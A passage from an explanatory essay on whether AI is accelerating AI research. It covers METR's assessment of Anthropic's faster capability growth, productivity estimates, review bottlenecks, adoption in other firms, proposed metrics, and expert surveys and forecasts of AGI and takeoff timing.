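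METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). The same calculation gives a speedup of about 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 times at the top. These figures assume that AI did not contribute to the old pace, so they may be slightly too low.

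Measures of activity and opinion at Anthropic have risen much more than this:

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as many | Company records, second quarter of 2026 |
| Research staff's output, compared with having no AI | About 4 times as much | Poll of 130 staff, March 2026 |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model, compared with having no AI | About 12 times as high | Informal Slack polls, October 2026 |
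| Growth of the capability index, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | METR's analysis, October 2026 |

The rows cover different periods, but their figures could still be consistent. Under Amdahl's law, for example, if the company did 44% of its work twelve times as fast and the rest at the same speed, it would be about 1.7 times as fast overall.

The staff estimates are probably also too high. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. Anthropic says that the number of lines overstates the productivity gain and that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. One likely source of error, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that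 an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so it didn't save the company four years of work.

As models reach the top of the available tests, assessments of their abilities depend more on opinion. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

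METR's index has its own problems. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

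METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence. METR's assessment is still much better evidence than a staff poll, but it covers only one company.

### One large step or a faster pace

Anthropic's own earlier assessments were lower than METR's. In September it found no sustained doubling of its pace. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer, unreleased models. All these estimates fall within METR's confidence interval, so they don't show that the pace rose between assessments.

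Much of the rise could come from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above earlier Anthropic models. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that this was because Anthropic had built a larger class of model. If so, progress might slow again once the growth of computing power returned to its trend. The same post notes that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. The writer Ramez Naam had Claude adjust the Mythos score to match the public scale and found a smaller jump, but the post says the adjustment may contain errors.

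Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) replies that the single-step explanation was reasonable only for public models. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, and their scores continued the faster trend. This is evidence against a jump followed by an immediate return to the old pace. But three models in about four months are too few to show how long the faster pace will last, or whether it is still increasing.

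The best score from any company on Epoch AI's public index has stayed close to its trend since 2024. Anthropic could still have sped up without much effect on that score if its best models were unreleased, or if it was partly catching up with a competitor. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) also interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. It is therefore too early to infer from Anthropic's data that the whole field has doubled its pace.

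The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### What AI does when nobody fixes the goal

Anthropic's most impressive results come from research tasks with a clear score. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

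In a less constrained test, two researchers and a group of Claude agents worked on getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents chose their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

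*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) removed more of this support. It gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the original authors may prefer their own approach. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that agents do much better when they can use a program to check whether they have succeeded.

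Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

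This comparison favours the AI, since Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the first kind and 20% on the second would make the better suggestion 42% of the time. A system like that shouldn't run a laboratory alone, but it could help a researcher who can recognise a good suggestion.

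### Where the extra work goes

Even when AI does a task well, the next stage of the work may not keep up. Suppose a software team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12. If AI lets the team write 80 changes a week but it can still review only 12, its finished output rises by 20%, and the other 68 changes wait for review.

At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. In Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, Mythos Preview found over ten thousand serious weaknesses within weeks, and fixing them became the limiting step.

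The gap is visible in software generally. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's code, recorded about a billion code submissions in 2025 but 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. People are probably not getting anything like 14 times as much useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a more careful comparison by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

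At the upper figure, developers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release takes more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra work may improve quality, which a count of releases doesn't measure. The flat downloads suggest that users' limited time and attention are a further bottleneck.

Bottlenecks can also move quickly. If AI doubled the number of changes the team can review from 12 to 24, finished output would double immediately, because the extra changes are already waiting for review. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change, and the company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents with its chatbot. A small gain in output today is therefore weak evidence about the size of the next gain. AI may soon be able to take over code review, but it can't remove a bottleneck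 such as a limited number of users.

### Firms outside the AI industry

AI adoption in the rest of the economy looks much more like ordinary diffusion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) discusses US Census data in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI. The survey question counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has reorganised around it, so the share is a poor guide to how deeply firms use AI.

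McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share that reported any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

This could have several causes. Many agents are new, and companies may not have reorganised to use them. Competition may lead companies to pass the benefits on to customers as lower prices. The survey also asked whether there was *any* effect, so companies that already profited from AI could be profiting much more without changing the figure. The data are evidence against a rapid, general rise in profits from simply adding agents to existing work.

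These figures don't tell us much about AI research. A model that speeds up Anthropic's programmers may have little effect on a hospital or a retailer for years. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reason as Reed: an AI company has plenty of data about its own research but may lack the data its systems need for other industries.

### What to track

Toner and colleagues' report came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. The participants described four ways in which automation might develop:

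- AI does more and more of the research, each improvement helps with the next, and progress explodes.
- AI does more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to sustain the acceleration, which fizzles out.
- AI automates some activities, and the others limit the overall pace.
- AI automates existing activities, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

AI's share of today's tasks rises at first in all four scenarios, so figures such as 80% of code or 26% of research can't show which one is under way.

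The workshop also ranked AI research tasks by difficulty, from engineering, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Evidence of progress on those may be scarce until shortly before AI can do everything, so they suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from each level to the next. Among company data, they particularly value the size and sophistication of the tasks people delegate to AI, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions.

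Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and recommend using them together. Several would help to explain Anthropic's doubling:

- *Compute efficiency*, which is much the same as the algorithmic efficiency discussed earlier, separates better methods from larger training runs.
- *Researchers' time* shows whether people have less to do or have moved to reviewing and to new tasks. Software could record it automatically, though this raises privacy problems.
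- *Capital share* is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing. It should rise if AI replaces staff, but it could also rise because experiments get bigger.
- *Controlled comparisons* would give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

The last of these would measure, on a small scale, the three quantities behind Cotra's milestones (output from people, from AI, and from both together). But it is expensive, and short tasks would leave out much of what makes real research difficult.

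Companies' measurements would be comparable only if the companies described tasks in the same way. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on the US government's database of occupations. Researchers could use it to survey staff, or to sort records of AI use into categories such as writing code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run.

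### Early takeoff or a productive tool

The evidence from Anthropic is what we would expect to see early in a takeoff driven by sub-human systems. AI that still has poor judgement appears to have substantially sped up work at a leading company, which uses each new model to build the next. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

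The same evidence also fits a very good tool. Toner and colleagues note that some observers compare AI's role in research to the move from paper to spreadsheets. People at Anthropic still choose the problems and judge the results, and AI mainly assists them. A tool can double a company's pace once without causing further doublings. The disagreement is about whether the gains will compound, and one measured acceleration can't settle that. These observations would help:

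| What to observe | Early takeoff | Productive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at AI companies | Keeps rising with no faster growth in computing power or staff | Stays near the new level or falls back |
| Researchers' work | People have steadily less to contribute | People move to new tasks that AI can't do |
| AI alone on whole projects | Catches up with people who use AI | Remains well behind them |
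| Learning jobs outside AI research | New models need much less data and adaptation | Each industry needs its own slow effort |

The first row is probably the most informative. If METR repeated its assessment in a year and found that the pace had risen from twice to four times the old pace, with computing power and staff growing as before, the case for compounding gains would be much stronger. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, that would point to a single step instead. The last row matters more for impact takeoff.

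Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. Someone who expects an explosion can blame AI's failure at a simple task on the software around the model, and someone who expects a plateau can say that a task AI automated was unusually easy to specify and check. A Redwood Research post is more optimistic about at least one measurement, that of how much AI helps staff. Its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if a credible measurement showed that AI was helping far more than he thinks, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if AI was helping less than they think.

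The public may get such measurements late. METR's conclusion depended on models that Anthropic hadn't released, and most of the supporting evidence remains secret. Ten months earlier, Toner and colleagues had warned that research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act outside it.

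## Surveys and forecasts

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive rely largely on people's judgement, because better measurements are not yet available. Researchers have collected these judgements for years, and the dates differ by decades depending on whether the question is about AI matching people at everything, taking over one field, or changing society.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, the 2023 one, with answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, not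 what companies would adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. A 50% chance by 2047 means the average probability reaches 50% in that year. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and the other half were certain it wouldn't, the result would be the same.

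| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that AI can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of recipients replied. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate most of the progress described in the last few sections. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

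The wording of a question can change forecasts as much as a year of news. Grace and colleagues asked half of the 2023 respondents for dates at fixed probabilities, and the other half for probabilities at fixed dates. Respondents asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

The last column of the table comes from a question about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents in 2023 put this 69 years after HLMI, and respondents in 2024 put it 56 years after. These gaps are puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* describes the 2023 results as "full of contradictions".

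Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.
- They may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction not to.
- Before the question on full automation, they had to consider four particular occupations and name one that they expected to be among the last to go.

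Physical work probably isn't enough to explain the gap. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that AI could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, which is earlier than their date for HLMI. Expecting a disruption doesn't explain much either, unless respondents thought a very long one was likely. The last suggestion seems more promising. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give the date for that job, while someone asked about "every task" may picture a very capable machine and give the date for that.

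An older survey supports the idea that the last few tasks account for much of the delay. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as the step from 21.5% to 90%. On Davidson's definition of takeoff, which starts at 20% of tasks, they expected takeoff to last more than 50 years, or about half as long if it ended at 90%.

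Survey respondents also seem to expect AI to take over some fields much earlier than others. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast for automating AI researchers moved earlier, while those for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants moved later. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating from those answers puts human-level performance in a typical area 19 years away, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for all occupations.

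The questions about an intelligence explosion start from HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The answers are therefore a forecast of takeoff in roughly Bostrom's sense and leave out any acceleration caused by weaker systems.

### Two kinds of "general" on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, avoids vague definitions by using a list of tests. It has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI system:

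| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by text | Passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | Gets 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Gets at least 75% in every subject of a broad exam called MMLU, and 90% on average |
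| Technical skill | Reaches the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American school exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learning and physical skill | Explores all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from instructions, using a robot |
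| Integration | One system does everything and can explain what it is doing | The same |

In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general system (about 1,900).

These tests make it easier to agree on whether the milestone has arrived, but they reveal little about its effects. Neither list includes choosing a research direction or running a company. A model could prove important theorems and still not count as weakly general because it learned an old video game too slowly. The four-year gap between the medians also depends partly on when a robot can build a model car, which has no obvious bearing on when AI could automate AI research. The Metaculus dates are therefore reasonable forecasts of general ability but poor estimates of when takeoff starts.

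### Asking about impact

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that covers both AI's abilities and its impact. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of such AI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%).

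The same panel expects large effects much earlier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert thought that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity or the car. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use almost the same examples for their middle level of transformation. The experts' typical forecast is therefore major change about a decade before AGI, but not on the scale of the industrial revolution. This comparison is rough because the institute asked the two questions at different times.

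Forecasts of AI use are easier to check later. Portfolio.hu reports that the panel's experts expected people to use generative AI in 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. But an hour of AI use can mean correcting a letter or designing a drug, so the share of hours is a weak measure of transformation.

Even careful questions can mislead, and the institute revised its 2025 report after critics pointed out a problem with one that asked what share of the panel would eventually choose a given answer. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 30% chance of very rapid progress, and that everyone will agree afterwards on whether it happened. The share who say it did will then be either about 100% or about 0%. The panellist thinks the low figure is more likely, so their median forecast for the share is 0%, which should not be read as a 0% chance of rapid progress.

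In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests a direct question about takeoff. If AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in physical fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make each calendar year? Someone who expects a fast takeoff might say centuries' worth, after a few months in which little seems to happen outside software. People who expect what Cotra calls a slow takeoff would still predict an unrecognisable world within a few years. She suspects that many sceptics expect only a modest speed-up, or none.

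Answers to Cotra's question show disagreements that can't be seen in AGI dates. She argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than people who use a stricter definition, even though both groups may expect the same things to happen.

### Forecasting each milestone separately

Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the software trials at Redwood Research described earlier, forecasts separately when AI will take over AI research and when it will take over physical industry. He uses Cotra's definition of parity, the point when losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the people. In March 2026, his median for parity in AI research at the leading company was early 2031. He expected parity in everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining, manufacturing and strategy, by late 2034. Cotra's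 medians for her similar milestones were somewhat earlier.

He also separates parity from full automation, which he defines as the point where removing all the people would slow research by only about 5%. He gave a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028 and about 26% for full automation. The small difference shows that he expects people's remaining contribution to shrink quickly once AI contributes more than they do.

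These forecasts are much easier to compare with each other than with dates for "AGI":

| Milestone | Source | When made | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Parity in AI research | Greenblatt | March 2026 | Early 2031 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Parity in AI production and war | Greenblatt | March 2026 | Late 2034 |
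| Every task (HLMI) | AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | After 2050 |
| Every occupation | AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2098 |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so the definitions don't account for the whole range. But the two AI Impacts dates came from the same survey.

Forecasting milestones separately can also show where people disagree. In Asterisk's debate on self-sufficient AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. Lee accepts that AI could be intelligent enough much sooner. His doubts are mainly about robots, which have to be cheap, dexterous and easy to repair, and about the unwritten knowledge of people who run chip factories. He thinks AI could in theory direct a society of people wearing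 cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. Most of the apparent 40-year disagreement is therefore about physical work and gives little reason to doubt an early takeoff in AI research.

### A worked example

The method is to name the effect that matters, list the abilities it requires, forecast when AI will have each one, and then forecast how long the next milestone will take. The dates in this example are invented.

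| Ability | Invented date |
|---|---|
| Writing and testing software | 2028 |
| Running experiments | 2030 |
| Choosing research directions | 2032 |
| Skilled manual work | 2037 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks takeoff will end in 2040, when AI can expand its own factories and power stations without people. If she counts takeoff from human-level AI, which requires all four abilities, it starts in 2037 and lasts three years. But she cares about AI research running without people, which doesn't require manual work. If she drops that requirement, takeoff starts in 2032 and lasts eight years, even though her forecast of what AI will be able to do and when hasn't changed.

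She might then realise that automated research would help develop better robots. If this brings the end forward to 2038, takeoff lasts six years. It still starts five years earlier than in her original forecast and takes twice as long.

It is hard to decide which abilities are necessary. Coding is measurable, but it is a limited proxy for AI research because, as Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, it takes up less and less of researchers' time as AI takes it over. Other parts of the job could lag by years. He also cites METR's rule of thumb that when AI succeeds at half of the tasks of a given length, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean AI could replace the staff.

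Using the latest date in the list is also only an approximation. If three necessary abilities each have an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance that all three arrive by then is only 12.5%. With two abilities, it is 25%. Removing an unnecessary ability from the list can therefore bring the forecast forward even if that ability wasn't expected to come last. The effect is smaller if the abilities tend to advance together.

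### The gap between two dates isn't the length of takeoff

Subtracting the median forecast for one milestone from the median for a later one usually overestimates how long takeoff will last. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 10 years away, and the second is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 7 years after it, whenever the first arrives. The median wait for the first milestone is 4 years. The nine equally likely waits for the second are 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 11, 12 and 17 years, with a median of 9. Subtracting the medians gives an interval of 5 years, but the median interval is 2.

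The gap between two median dates can be longer than the median time between the events, because each step has some chance of taking very long, and the chances add up. For example, Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the interval itself, if parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. He also expects a shorter interval if parity comes early, because the conditions that bring it early would also speed up what follows. Forecasters should therefore estimate the interval directly, conditional on when it begins.

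### How the forecasters have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years later. The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

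The mathematics question is a conspicuous case, and one surprise doesn't refute a forecast that gave it some probability. But the pattern extends beyond that question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Greenblatt had also expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's usual tasks, but now puts it at 20 times. Partly for this reason, he roughly doubled his probability of full research automation by the end of 2028. He warns that his numbers are unstable, and says he had moved back towards later dates in the week before he published them.

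Forecasts have sometimes dated physical automation too early. Lee once wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later they worked but still weren't everywhere. Forecasters who dated progress in mathematics too late may therefore still be dating the automation of mines and hospitals too early, so moving all their dates earlier by the same amount would be a mistake. None of the broad milestones in the table has clearly arrived, and there is no record yet of how well anyone predicts the intervals between them.

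Opinion about when AGI will arrive also changes faster than the evidence. Wiblin says he set out to explain why people's expected dates were getting later, but opinion reversed before he published. The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at a fairly steady pace throughout.

### What disagreement can reveal

If researchers all answered 2042 because they had read the same few arguments, surveying another thousand would make the average more precise but no more likely to be right. Surveys are better evidence of who disagrees and about what. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This suggests that the AI Impacts dates would have been earlier if more company researchers had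 answered, but it doesn't show which group is right. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies.

The 25 interviewees agreed more about AI research than about explosive growth. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research for their own use.

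In a small poll from October 2026, 103 researchers disagreed widely about AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI more loosely than HLMI, requiring only that it do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Slightly more, 26%, thought AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, so at least a few must think that self-improvement has arrived before AGI.

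Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 44% of those asked thought their own date for HLMI differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, and only 10% thought it differed a lot, but the forecasts varied very widely.
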